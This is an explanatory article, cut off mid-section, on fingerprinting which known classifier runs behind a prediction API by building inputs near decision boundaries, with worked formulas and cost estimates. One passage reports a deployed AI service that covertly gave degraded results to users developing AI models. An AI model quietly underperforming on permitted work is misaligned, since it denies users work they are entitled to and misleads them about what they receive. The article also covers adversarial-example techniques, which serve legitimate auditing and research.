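# Identifying which known classifier is behind a prediction API using inputs near decision boundaries

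## What is being identified, and what can the tester see?

A prediction API is an online service that runs a machine-learning model on an input, such as a photograph or a recording, and returns the result. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay on the provider's computers, so the customer relies on the provider to say which model produced an answer. The customer can check the provider's claim by sending chosen inputs and comparing the replies with those of models whose behaviour is already known. One way to do this uses boundary samples, which are inputs that the known models label differently.

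Suppose a clothing retailer pays for an image classifier, model A, to sort product photographs into categories. The retailer suspects that the service is instead running model B, a smaller network that costs the provider less per photograph. Both models are published, and the retailer can run copies of them on its own machine, though not at the volume its business needs. Both label most photographs correctly, so everyday traffic provides little evidence of which one is running. The service returns one word per photograph, such as "shirt", "coat" or "dress". The retailer is the tester, A and B are the candidates, and the network that answers is the served model.

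*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a commercial reason to suspect that a language model has been substituted. A provider can save memory and computing time by answering with a smaller model of the same family, or with a compressed copy, while billing for the original. The paper also mentions a more innocent explanation, that an overloaded service may pass requests to whatever similar model has spare capacity.

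### From scores to a label

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. A neural network first computes a real number for every label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose model A gives a photograph the logits 2.0 for "shirt", 1.8 for "coat" and −1.0 for "dress". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.535, 0.438 and 0.027, and the service returns "shirt". The difference between the two highest probabilities, here 0.097, is the confidence gap. The model's decision boundary is the set of all inputs where this gap is zero and the two leading labels tie. A small gap therefore signals that the boundary is near, although it measures a difference in probability rather than how far the image is from the boundary. *iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme,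 2021), which introduced the two-phase method of building boundary samples, uses the gap to approximate that distance.

A service that returns only the winning label gives top-1 output, and one that returns the *k* most probable labels in order gives top-*k* output. A longer list helps the tester because it gives two models more ways to differ. With 1,000 classes there are 1,000 possible top-1 answers, about 997 million ordered top-3 answers and roughly 990 trillion ordered top-5 answers, though real models use only a small fraction of these. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022), a study of how to recognise image classifiers from ordinary pictures, covers top-1, top-3 and top-5 output and assumes that the service withholds the probabilities, a setting called label-only access. At the other extreme is white-box access, in which the tester holds the weights and can read the logits, the confidence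 gap and the gradients, which give the direction in which to alter each pixel to raise or lower a score.

### How candidates differ

The retailer's A and B are different networks, and such candidates usually disagree on many inputs. Maho and colleagues put the top-1 accuracy of the classic networks between 70 and 85 percent on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two networks at the ends of that range must label at least 15 percent of the test images differently, because the more accurate one is right and the other wrong on at least that many. Networks with equal accuracy can also differ. Training involves random choices, so even two networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure end up with different boundaries.

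Candidates may also be variants, which are altered copies of one network. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, pruning removes some of them, and fine-tuning trains the network a little further. A provider can also leave the weights alone and process the input, for instance by compressing each image first. Maho and colleagues count an altered copy as a plausible variant only if it loses less than 15 percent of the original's accuracy, so a copy of a network with 80 percent accuracy must stay above 68 percent. They built 1,081 models from 35 originals in this way and found that variants are mostly closer to their own original than to any other network, with some confusions.

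The smallest differences arise when the weights are identical and only the processor changes. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same trained network, inside the same software container, on one group of AMD processors and three groups of Intel processors. The probabilities differed so slightly that the predicted labels were almost always the same. On one image built to make the labels differ, an AMD Rome processor gave "shirt" at 50.00011 percent and an Intel Sandy Bridge processor gave "coat" at 49.99996 percent. Their algorithm addresses only this case. Extending it to tell different networks or variants apart needs separate evidence.

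Language models also vary in how easy they are to tell apart. Cai and colleagues report that a text classifier in earlier work was about 98 percent accurate at identifying which of several different models wrote a passage, and about 80 percent accurate at telling larger from smaller models in one series. When they used the same set-up to tell four models from their quantised copies, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, which is chance level.

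### Detection, identification and the list of suspects

"Is it model A?" and "which of these *n* models is it?" are separate questions. The first is detection, in which the tester starts with the hypothesis that the served model is A, sends queries, and then accepts or rejects the hypothesis. The tester can wrongly accuse an honest provider or pass a dishonest one. *AgentProv* (2026) reports an example of the first error with language models, in which a test that relied on the wording of replies rejected the claimed model although the provider was serving it.

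In identification, the tester starts with no favoured hypothesis and ends with either a name from the list or no decision. The tester could run one detection after another until something matched, but Maho and colleagues treat identification as a separate task because one well-chosen input can eliminate several candidates at once. The two tasks are nearly the same for the retailer with two suspects, but they differ when there are thirty.

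A tester can conclude more from an API's answers when it knows every model that might be behind the API. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the models the tester knows and $\mathcal{B}$ for the models that might be behind the API. In a closed set, $\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{B}$, so the served model is certain to be a candidate. In an open set, $\mathcal{B}$ also contains models that the tester does not have. Suppose each model always gives the same label to the same image, and the retailer sends a photograph that A labels "shirt" and B labels "coat". If the service returns "coat" and the served model must be A or B, then it is B. If the provider might be running a third network, the label still shows that the retailer is not getting A, the model it paid for, but the served model could be either B or the third network.

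Even with a closed set, the tester cannot distinguish two candidates that give the same label to every input the tester can send. Maho and colleagues list this as one of the ways their procedure can end. The hardware study assumes a closed set, which is reasonable where a cloud company offers a short list of processor types. A customer auditing a secretive supplier nearly always faces an open set, and needs a statistical rule for deciding when no candidate fits.

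### What the tester can run, and what it costs

The tester usually has white-box access to the candidates and can query them as often as computing time allows. The API returns only labels, usually for a fee, and a provider that does not want to be examined may be monitoring the queries. The tester therefore does most of the work before querying the API, by finding inputs that separate the candidates and recording the label each candidate gives.

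The tester queries the candidates to make the samples, then queries the unknown API to identify its model. These two query counts are kept separate. The tester can reuse the samples as long as the candidates stay the same, but each new check of the service requires more queries to the API.

The distinction between local and remote queries does not match this division. A local query runs on the tester's own machine, while a remote query runs elsewhere and is slower or costs money. In the 2021 hardware method, the tester owns one candidate processor and rents the others as cloud machines, so building the samples already takes remote queries. These count as part of building the samples because they go to known machines, which return predictions and gradients, and not to the service under suspicion.

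The retailer is also better placed than many customers, because A and B are published. When the advertised model is proprietary, the tester does not have its weights and has to collect reference answers from a source it trusts, such as the developer's own API. The tester then cannot compute the model's gradients, which offer the most direct way to steer an image towards a boundary.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and their uses

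A set of inputs, together with the labels a particular model gives them, acts as a fingerprint that a tester can take from the finished model without anyone having planned for it. A watermark is something the developer deliberately trains into the model, such as an unusual reply to a secret input, in order to recognise the model later. A customer checking a supplier can fingerprint any candidate it can query, but can look for a watermark only if a developer put one there and revealed how to find it. The terms are not quite settled in the literature. Schlögl and colleagues call their boundary samples "telltale watermarks", but they mean the small change to the image and leave the network unchanged.

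Identification has uses besides auditing a supplier. Schlögl and colleagues consider a model owner who licenses the model for particular machines, perhaps ones with a secure billing device. If a prediction shows signs of having been computed on a different processor, the licensee may have bypassed that device. Most fingerprinting work before 2022 aimed to help developers prove ownership when they suspected that a rival's service was running a stolen copy of their model. Maho and colleagues add more troubling uses. A company may want to know which model a competitor has put into production, and an attacker can fool a classifier more easily after learning which one it is. If it is a published network, the attacker can download it and prepare deceptive inputs offline. The queries look much the same in all these cases, so a provider that blocks them to stop attackers also blocks its auditors.

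### Services that changed, and services that ran something else

Commercial prediction APIs can change while customers are using them. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in April 2020 and again in April 2021, using twelve fixed datasets covering sentiment in text, emotion in faces and spoken words. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but Google's speech service changed by more than 20 points on one set of spoken digits, and IBM's lost 7 points on another, partly because the newer model misclassified "four" as "five" more often. *HAPI* (2022), a collection of such predictions that runs to 2022, found significant changes in all the spoken-command services and in a third of the services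 for the other two tasks. It also shows that accuracy is a poor way to recognise a model, because Microsoft's service changed 3 percent of its predictions on one set of faces while its accuracy hardly moved.

These changes point to updates rather than substitution in the retailer's sense, and they don't show whether any provider broke a promise about a specific model. The nearest thing to documented substitution comes from resellers of language models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to pass requests on to official models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and reports the nearest match in a database of known models.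 Eleven of the 24 matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the three resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

The authors call this supporting evidence rather than proof, which seems right. In a trial with endpoints whose models they knew, the tool wrongly flagged honest ones 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, far fewer than the eleven mismatches found. But two of the eleven pointed to a larger sibling of the advertised model (GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini), which saving money would not explain. The GLM-4-9B matches were also loose, much further from the database entry than the official GPT-5 was from its own. A model missing from the database could have produced the same result. The evidence that those resellers were not serving GPT-5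 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were serving GLM-4-9B, as one would expect with an open set.

Developers, too, sometimes answer with a model other than the one the customer selected, and say so. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would handle requests that its filters linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and that users would see a notice each time. It said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such handover. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page warns developers that the service may reroute some security-related requests to GPT-5.2. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a plan to notify users of that model when this happens, which suggests that rerouting began before the notices did.

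Fable 5 also had a restriction that Anthropic hid from users. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that researchers found the service gave worse results to people using it to develop AI models. Anthropic apologised within days and switched to visibly handing such requests to Opus 4.8. The list of changes in Anthropic's technical documentation for the model implies that the hidden restriction worked differently from the other safeguards, so users may have been getting something closer to an altered Fable 5 than to another model under its name.

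In all these handovers, the served model depends on the request. A reseller can also switch models at random. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that send only a fraction of requests, such as one in ten, to a cheaper substitute. The retailer's question assumes that a single model answers every photograph. If the provider instead sent a tenth of its ordinary traffic to model B, a few well-made samples might still all reach model A.

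## Why does an input near a decision boundary tell two models apart?

Ordinary photographs seldom help the retailer tell models A and B apart, because both models usually give them the same label. The useful inputs lie between the two models' decision boundaries, where the labels differ.

### The region between the boundaries

A model's label changes only where an input crosses that model's decision boundary. Suppose the retailer takes a photograph that both A and B label "shirt" and alters it gradually until both label it "coat". If A's label changes before B's, every image between the two changes gets "coat" from A and "shirt" from B. Those images form the disagreement region along that path, and any of them can serve as a boundary sample. With many classes and many ways to alter an image, the region has a more complicated shape. Its edge still always lies on the boundary of A or of B,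 because two models cannot go from agreeing to disagreeing unless one of them changes its label.

Suppose that positions along the path run from 0 to 1, and that A switches from "shirt" to "coat" at 0.50 and B at 0.52. A random point falls between the two switches 2 percent of the time, so the tester would need 50 random points on average to find one that separates the models, and 149 for a 95 percent chance of finding one. A point at 0.51 separates them every time, and the labels stay different as long as neither boundary moves by as much as 0.01. A point at 0.501 also separates them, but its margin is only 0.001, so it fails if A's boundary moves slightly more than that. Small changes to the input, such as rounding, use up the same margin.

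Random guessing works much worse on images, which have hundreds or thousands of pixel values instead of one coordinate. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), which presents a method for recognising stolen copies of a classifier, points out that the boundary takes up a negligible part of the space of possible images, so random sampling might never hit it. Methods for building samples therefore usually start from an existing image and alter it to move it towards the boundary.

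The 2 percent in the example also depends on drawing points evenly from the space. Real photographs cluster in some parts of the space and are absent from others, so the share of photographs that two models label differently can be larger or smaller than the share of the space where they disagree. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures how much a boundary varies between training runs by the share of real inputs that two networks label differently, averaged over pairs of networks from repeated runs.

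### How far away is the boundary?

The distance from an image to a decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that makes the two leading labels tie. Computing it exactly is intractable for a deep network, according to *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), so researchers approximate it by treating the logits as if they changed at a constant rate around the image. Let $u$ be the label that the model gives to image $x$, and $v$ another label. The difference $z_u - z_v$ is the lead of $u$ over $v$. The length of its gradient is the fastest rate at which a change to the pixels can reduce that lead. Dividing the lead by the rate gives the first-order distance:

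$$d \approx \frac{|z_u(x) - z_v(x)|}{\|\nabla_x\,(z_u(x) - z_v(x))\|}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used this formula to find very small changes that make a classifier err. The formula is exact when every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The bars in the denominator stand for Euclidean length, but other measures of change also work. To limit the largest change to any one pixel, the tester replaces the denominator with the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, a case that *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) also covers.

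The confidence gap doesn't measure distance to the boundary, because it ignores the length of the gradient. The photograph with logits of 2.0 for "shirt" and 1.8 for "coat" has a lead of 0.2 and a confidence gap of 0.097. The boundary is about 0.02 away if the gradient has length 10 and about 2 away if it has length 0.1, but the gap is the same in both cases. The gap can also change when the boundary doesn't move. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten raises the gap on this photograph from 0.097 to 0.76, but it changes no labels, because the same label still has the highest score. The first-order distance also stays the same, since the lead and the gradient both grow tenfold.

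The label with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose "shirt" leads "coat" by 0.2 with a gradient of length 2, and leads "dress" by 3.0 with a gradient of length 60. The boundary with "coat" is then 0.1 away and the boundary with "dress" is 0.05 away. This is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method calculates the distance for every other label and takes the smallest.

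Schlögl and colleagues use the gap, which is good enough while a search follows one image on one model, because the gap and the distance reach zero together. It is much less reliable for comparing two images or two networks.

The first-order distance has its own error because logits do not change at a constant rate. *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the term that the approximation drops, the difference between the two logits' departures from a straight line. When the logits vary smoothly, this term shrinks faster than the distance, so the estimate improves as the image nears the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recalculate after each step for this reason, though this does not guarantee that they find the shortest route.

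In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) directly measured how boundaries bend in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the original image in some directions and away from it in others. They also looked for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary lay close to an image, and found that the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. A tester can therefore reach the boundary from one photograph in many directions, and if one fails to separate the candidates, another may succeed.

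### Same design, different random start

Random choices made in training can shift a network's boundary because the data do not fix exactly where it goes. Suppose that on the line from 0 to 1, all the training photographs up to 0.40 are shirts and all those from 0.60 are coats. Boundaries at 0.50 and 0.52 both classify every training photograph correctly. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on the training data. The loss has many separate low points, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches.

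*Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) shows that different starting weights lead to different solutions and different predictions, even with very simple models and artificial data. Shuffling the training examples adds to the differences. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists data sampling and parallel execution on graphics processors as further sources of randomness, so a developer who reuses the same starting weights may still get a different decision boundary.

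Cao and colleagues measured this difference on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They built 100 inputs just past its decision boundary, then trained 50 more networks of the same design from other random starts. For each new network they recorded the matching rate, here the share of the 100 inputs that it labeled the same way as the original. The rate was never above 9 percent, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was never above 2 percent. By comparison, any two of the CIFAR-10 networks must agree on roughly 82 percent or more of the ordinary test images, because each was about 91 to 92 percent accurate.

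The method changes each input so that it gets a label only the original network is likely to give it, which is probably why the rates are so far below one half. The experiment was about detection rather than identification, but it provides evidence that near-boundary inputs can distinguish different networks, which Schlögl and colleagues did not test.

### Where an attacker would keep going

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who cannot examine the target model often builds the example on another model and relies on it to transfer, meaning that the target also mislabels it. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) shows that an example transfers if and only if the original and altered inputs also lie on different sides of one of the target's decision boundaries. To tell two candidate models apart, a tester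 instead needs an example that does not transfer, where the alteration crosses a boundary of one model but not of the other.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured both distances for two neural networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered each image in a direction that fooled the first network. Along that direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from the second network's boundary. The attack used an alteration of length 5, which goes well past both boundaries. If the second boundary comes after the first, a tester working with these averages would stop at about 1.80, which is 0.16 past the first boundary and 0.16 short of the second.

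In the same study, the distance between the boundaries grew to 0.63 when the second network had been trained to classify adversarial examples correctly (adversarial training). That distance was still far too small to stop an attack of length 5, but it would give a tester twice as wide a gap in which to place inputs that the two networks classify differently.

An adversarial input that fools one model but not the other is useful to the tester because the two models label it differently. In another of Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, inputs altered along random combinations of adversarial directions fooled the first of two networks 99 percent of the time and the second 89 percent, so at least 10 percent of them fooled only the first. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, so at least 17 percent fooled only the first.

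Cao and colleagues also found that inputs too far past the boundary are worse at telling models apart. For comparison with their own method, they built inputs with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that alters every pixel in a single step and tends to produce inputs far past the boundary. Other networks of the same design gave up to 66 percent of these inputs the same label as the original model did, compared with at most 9 percent of the inputs close to the boundary.

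### Closer candidates leave less room

The more alike two candidates are, the narrower the region between their boundaries. If B's boundary in the line example were at 0.5002 instead of 0.52, a random point would separate the models once in 5,000 tries. Even the best sample would have a margin of only 0.0001, so a smaller disturbance than in the original example could spoil it.

The published results fit this pattern. Cao and colleagues needed about 76 seconds to build each near-boundary input for a network trained on ImageNet, and each of ten networks with other architectures matched the original on at most 1 of the 100 inputs. Schlögl and colleagues looked for inputs that one network would classify differently on different processors, and found none for ImageNet in reasonable time. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different search methods and Schlögl and colleagues needed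 one type of processor to disagree with all the others. Still, one would expect separating inputs to be harder to find when the boundaries differ only through rounding errors in the arithmetic. Schlögl and colleagues also leave open whether their samples can be made to work after rounding pixel values to eight bits, the precision of most image files.

Moving an input further from one model's boundary helps its label survive changes to that model, but if the two candidates are close, the input soon reaches the other model's boundary. Cao and colleagues' method has a setting for this distance. A larger value makes both altered copies of the original model and unrelated models more likely to give the expected label.

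### Frontier stitching

Researchers used near-boundary inputs to recognise models before boundary samples were introduced. *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) aims to let a developer recognise a leaked copy of its own model behind someone else's API. The developer needs a key, which is a secret set of inputs that the marked model answers distinctively. Ordinary training images make a poor key because any accurate model labels them correctly. The developer could retrain the model to give unusual labels to arbitrary images far from its boundary, but that would damage its accuracy elsewhere. The label of an input near the boundary depends heavily on the particular model, because a slight shift of the boundary is enough to change it.

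Frontier stitching starts by altering images to bring them closer to the decision boundary. The developer builds a key from these images, half of which the model now gets wrong and half of which it still gets right. The developer then fine-tunes the model until it labels the whole key correctly. This moves the boundary around the images the model got wrong, while the images it already got right limit how much the boundary moves elsewhere.

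The developer checks a suspect service by sending it the key and counting the wrong answers. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked model has an even chance of getting each input right. With a key of 100 inputs, they report a match if the service makes fewer than 42 errors. They tested the method on three networks trained on MNIST. Marking the simplest network reduced its accuracy by an average of 0.4 percent with 20 inputs and 0.8 percent with 100.

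The assumption of even chances failed when the alterations were small. Some unmarked networks passed the test because they still classified the altered images correctly, and the correct label was also the label in the key. These false matches disappeared with the largest alterations tested. An input near a model's boundary therefore doesn't help identify that model if other models give the input the same label.

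## How is a separating input built, and why do local queries come first?

To tell model A from model B, the retailer needs an image that lies past one model's boundary but not the other's. Schlögl and colleagues make such images by changing an ordinary test image in many small steps. They take most of the steps on their own machine, where they can easily run many queries, and query the candidate processors only when the image is almost on the boundary. The same researchers had proposed these boundary samples slightly earlier, in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021), as a way to distinguish machines by the predicted label alone.

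### Steps that shrink near the boundary

The search adapts the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that alters every pixel. An attacker can also repeat it in small steps:

$$x_i = x_{i-1} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x m(x_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $x_{i-1}$ is the current image, $m$ is the model and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by $\alpha$. Schlögl and colleagues preferred many small steps because they expected these to distort the image less than a few large ones.

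The tester wants to stop beside the boundary, so Schlögl and colleagues add two factors to the step:

$$x_i = x_{i-1} + c\,\delta\,\alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x m(x_{i-1})\big)$$

The factor $\delta$ is the confidence gap, so the steps get smaller as the image nears the boundary. The factor $c$ is −1 when the model classifies the image correctly and +1 otherwise. These signs make sense if $m(x)$ is the model's score for the correct label. With $c = -1$, each step lowers the score for "shirt" and pushes the image towards the boundary. If a step crosses the boundary and the label becomes "coat", $c$ changes to +1 and the next step pushes the image back.

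The researchers set $\alpha$ to $10^{-4}$. One of their images, a small greyscale picture of a shirt, started with a 95.59 percent probability for the correct label on the local machine. The gap was therefore at least 0.91, and the first step changed each pixel by a little over 0.00009. When the gap falls to 0.01, a step changes each pixel by 0.000001.

The choice of $\alpha$ affects whether the image converges on the boundary and how quickly. Close to the boundary, the gap is roughly proportional to the remaining distance $d$, so it can be modeled as $\delta = s\,d$, where $s$ is the rate at which the gap grows with distance. A step then covers $\alpha s d$ and leaves a distance of $(1 - \alpha s)\,d$. If $\alpha s$ is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and about 110 steps reduce the gap from 0.1 to $10^{-6}$. If $\alpha s$ is 1.5, each step overshoots by half the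 remaining distance, but the image still gets closer to the boundary, alternating sides. If $\alpha s$ is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. Schlögl and colleagues likewise report that too large an $\alpha$ makes the image bounce around the boundary without getting closer.

When $\alpha$ is too small, the search stalls, sometimes because of rounding. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just above 0.5 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, and adding less than half that spacing leaves the number unchanged. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-4}$, a pixel just above 0.5 stops changing once the gap falls below about 0.0003, long before the search reaches its target. Darker pixels have finer spacing, so they keep changing for longer.

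Schlögl and colleagues detect a stall when two consecutive steps produce identical predictions. They then multiply $\delta$ by a scaling factor repeatedly until the predictions change, and then return to the true gap. Suppose the gap is $10^{-5}$ and the factor is ten. The first increase gives a step of $10^{-8}$, still too small to move the pixel in the example above, but the second gives $10^{-7}$, which moves it.

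The local phase ends when the gap is below $10^{-6}$, or ideally $10^{-7}$, and fails if it hasn't reached the target after 2,000 steps. The target must be this small because the processors differ so little. On the finished shirt image, the three groups of processors that returned "shirt" gave that label probabilities within $7 \times 10^{-7}$ of one another, so an image with a much larger gap would get the same label from all of them.

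### Checking both candidates

The remote phase uses the rented cloud machines, which are known candidates and return gradients as well as predictions. The tester queries the unknown API only later, with the finished image, and requests only a label.

In each round of the remote phase, the tester sends the current image to both candidates. If their labels differ, the image separates them and the search ends. If the labels agree, the tester takes the next step along the gradient of the candidate with the smaller confidence gap, using the same formula as before. The tester stops an unsuccessful search after 500 rounds.

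On the line where A switches from "shirt" to "coat" at 0.50 and B switches at 0.52, an image at 0.49 gets "shirt" from both. A's boundary is nearer, so if A also has the smaller gap, the tester follows A's gradient. A step to 0.505 produces "coat" from A and "shirt" from B, which completes the sample. A step to 0.53 would cross both boundaries and produce "coat" from both. The sign $c$ then reverses, B's boundary is now nearer, and a step back along B's gradient may land between the two boundaries.

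The local machine does not have to be one of the candidates. In the example published by Schlögl and colleagues, the local processor was an Intel Coffee Lake, which is not in any of the four groups they wanted to distinguish, although they describe the method as if the local machine were a candidate. A local machine is useful as long as its boundary lies close to the candidates' boundaries, because it can then bring the image most of the way to theirs.

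### What the local phase saves

Let $L$ be the number of local steps, $R$ the number of remote rounds and $n$ the number of remote candidates. If $c_{\text{local}}$ and $c_{\text{remote}}$ are the costs of one local and one remote query, including the gradient, the building cost of a sample is:

$$C = L\,c_{\text{local}} + R\,n\,c_{\text{remote}}$$

Suppose a local query costs 0.001 cents and a remote query 0.1 cents. A sample that takes 300 local steps and 40 remote rounds, each querying two candidates, costs 0.3 + 8 = 8.3 cents. If the tester skips the local phase and the image still needs 340 steps, all of them remote queries to both candidates, the sample costs 68 cents, about eight times as much. If each local query takes 10 milliseconds and each remote query 200, sent one after another, the search takes 19 seconds with the local phase and 136 without it.

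Failed searches reduce this advantage. A search that passes the local phase but fails after all 500 remote rounds costs about one dollar at these prices, far more than a successful one. If the tester has one such failure for every success, a finished sample costs about $1.09 with the local phase and $1.68 without it. A lower limit on remote rounds would make failures cheaper but would cut off some searches that would have succeeded.

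Schlögl and colleagues note that the two phases are very similar and that a tester could skip the local phase and begin the remote phase with an unaltered image. They put the local phase first because their cloud machines were slower and much more expensive to query. They give no prices and did not compare the search with and without the local phase, so the eightfold saving above comes from assumed figures. Nobody has shown that each local step replaces one remote round. If the local machine's boundary were far from the candidates' boundaries, the remote phase would have to cover the remaining distance.

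The retailer runs both candidates, which are published networks, on its own machine, so each query used to build the input costs only 0.001 cents. Starting with one network still saves some computing, since 300 steps on A followed by 40 rounds on both takes 380 queries instead of 680, but this saves only 0.3 cents. Finishing the search before querying the paid service matters more to the retailer.

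### A search designed for different networks

Schlögl and colleagues tested the 2021 search only on one network running on different processors, so using it on A and B is an extension. First-order distance would be a better basis than the confidence gap for choosing which gradient to follow. The search also stops at the first input on which the networks disagree. That input may be very close to one boundary, even though different networks often leave room for one with a wider margin.

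Cao and colleagues provide a search that they did test against different networks. They start with an image that the model labels $i$, pick another label $j$, and look for the image $x$ that minimises a penalty:

$$\min_x \; \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first term reaches zero when the logit for label $j$ exceeds the logit for label $i$ by at least $k$. The second reaches zero when no label other than $j$ has a higher logit than $i$. When the whole penalty is zero, the model labels the image $j$, with $i$ in second place, so the image lies just past the boundary between those two labels.

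Suppose $i$ is "shirt", $j$ is "coat" and $k$ is 0.5. The photograph with logits of 2.0 for "shirt", 1.8 for "coat" and −1.0 for "dress" has a penalty of 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.5 = 0.7, all from the first term. If the search changes the logits to 1.7 for "shirt" and 2.2 for "coat" while "dress" stays low, the penalty is zero and the search stops.

The setting $k$ is the margin, in logits, by which the new label must lead. Dividing $k$ by the length of the gradient of $Z_j - Z_i$ gives the rough distance from the decision boundary. The same $k$ can therefore correspond to different distances in two networks whose logits have different scales.

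Cao and colleagues minimise the penalty with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each pixel. They start from a training image or random noise and allow up to 1,000 iterations. No search reached that limit, and most took only a few iterations.

This search was faster than the Carlini-Wagner method, an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. It took 76 seconds per ImageNet image, while Carlini-Wagner took about 20 minutes. The difference was larger on smaller images. Building 100 inputs for a CIFAR-10 network took 38 seconds with this search and more than five and a half hours with Carlini-Wagner, though the two sets of inputs worked about equally well for recognising the model.

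The speed comes from not requiring the smallest possible change. On CIFAR-100, the average change had a Euclidean length of 1.29, against 0.64 for the Carlini-Wagner method. Even so, 76 seconds is surprisingly long for a search that usually needs a few iterations, since the one-step gradient sign method took about 0.12 seconds per ImageNet image in the same tests. A few slow searches or a fixed start-up time could explain the difference. Schlögl and colleagues report steps instead of seconds, so the speeds of the two searches can't be compared directly.

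Cao and colleagues' penalty involves only one network, which means that nothing in it keeps the image short of B's boundary. The retailer can build images for A and discard any that B labels the same way, at a cost of one local query per image. Few would be lost if A and B differed as much as the ImageNet networks in that study. The retailer could also add a term for B, using B's logits:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z^B_j(x) - Z^B_i(x) + k_B\big)$$

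This term is zero when B still prefers "shirt" to "coat" by at least $k_B$. The search would then look for an image with a margin on both sides. Cao and colleagues did not test this further extension.

### When the candidates return only labels

Both searches need gradients from the candidates. But if the only reference for a proprietary classifier is the developer's API, the tester may get just labels, with no confidence gap to show that the boundary is near.

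The tester can locate a boundary by bisection. It takes one image that the candidate labels "shirt" and another that it labels "coat". The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The tester queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the distance, so 20 queries narrow a distance of 1 to just under $10^{-6}$. Doing this separately for two candidates takes 40 queries. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct a network's weights from its answers. It uses the same bisection to find a first boundary point, then follows the boundary from there.

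The tester can often manage with fewer queries, because it needs only a point between the two boundaries. It sends each midpoint to both candidates and stops when their labels differ. Suppose the search covers the line from 0.2 to 0.9, with A's boundary at 0.50 and B's at 0.52:

| Midpoint | Label from A | Label from B | Part of the line kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | coat | coat | 0.2 to 0.55 |
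| 0.375 | shirt | shirt | 0.375 to 0.55 |
| 0.4625 | shirt | shirt | 0.4625 to 0.55 |
| 0.50625 | coat | shirt | search ends |

The search takes eight queries, four to each candidate. If B's boundary were at 0.5002, the search would take at most 12 midpoints, or 24 queries. While the candidates agree, the remaining part of the line contains both boundaries, so it cannot become shorter than the distance between them. The sample at 0.50625 is close to A's boundary. With a few more queries on either side, the tester could move the sample towards the middle, at 0.51.

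*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called ADBA that saves queries in a similar way. To find which of two directions reaches the boundary sooner, the attacker shortens the alteration in both directions together until one of them no longer changes the label, which avoids measuring either distance exactly.

Bisection searches a single line, so it cannot separate the candidates if their boundaries meet that line at the same point. Rounding also ends the search once the midpoint equals one of the ends. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1 in the 32-bit format, this happens after about 24 halvings of a distance of 1. This makes it hard to distinguish processors, whose boundaries differ only through rounding errors. A gradient search can change direction after each step, which may help it find an input on which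 the candidates disagree.

### Choosing the line with a local stand-in

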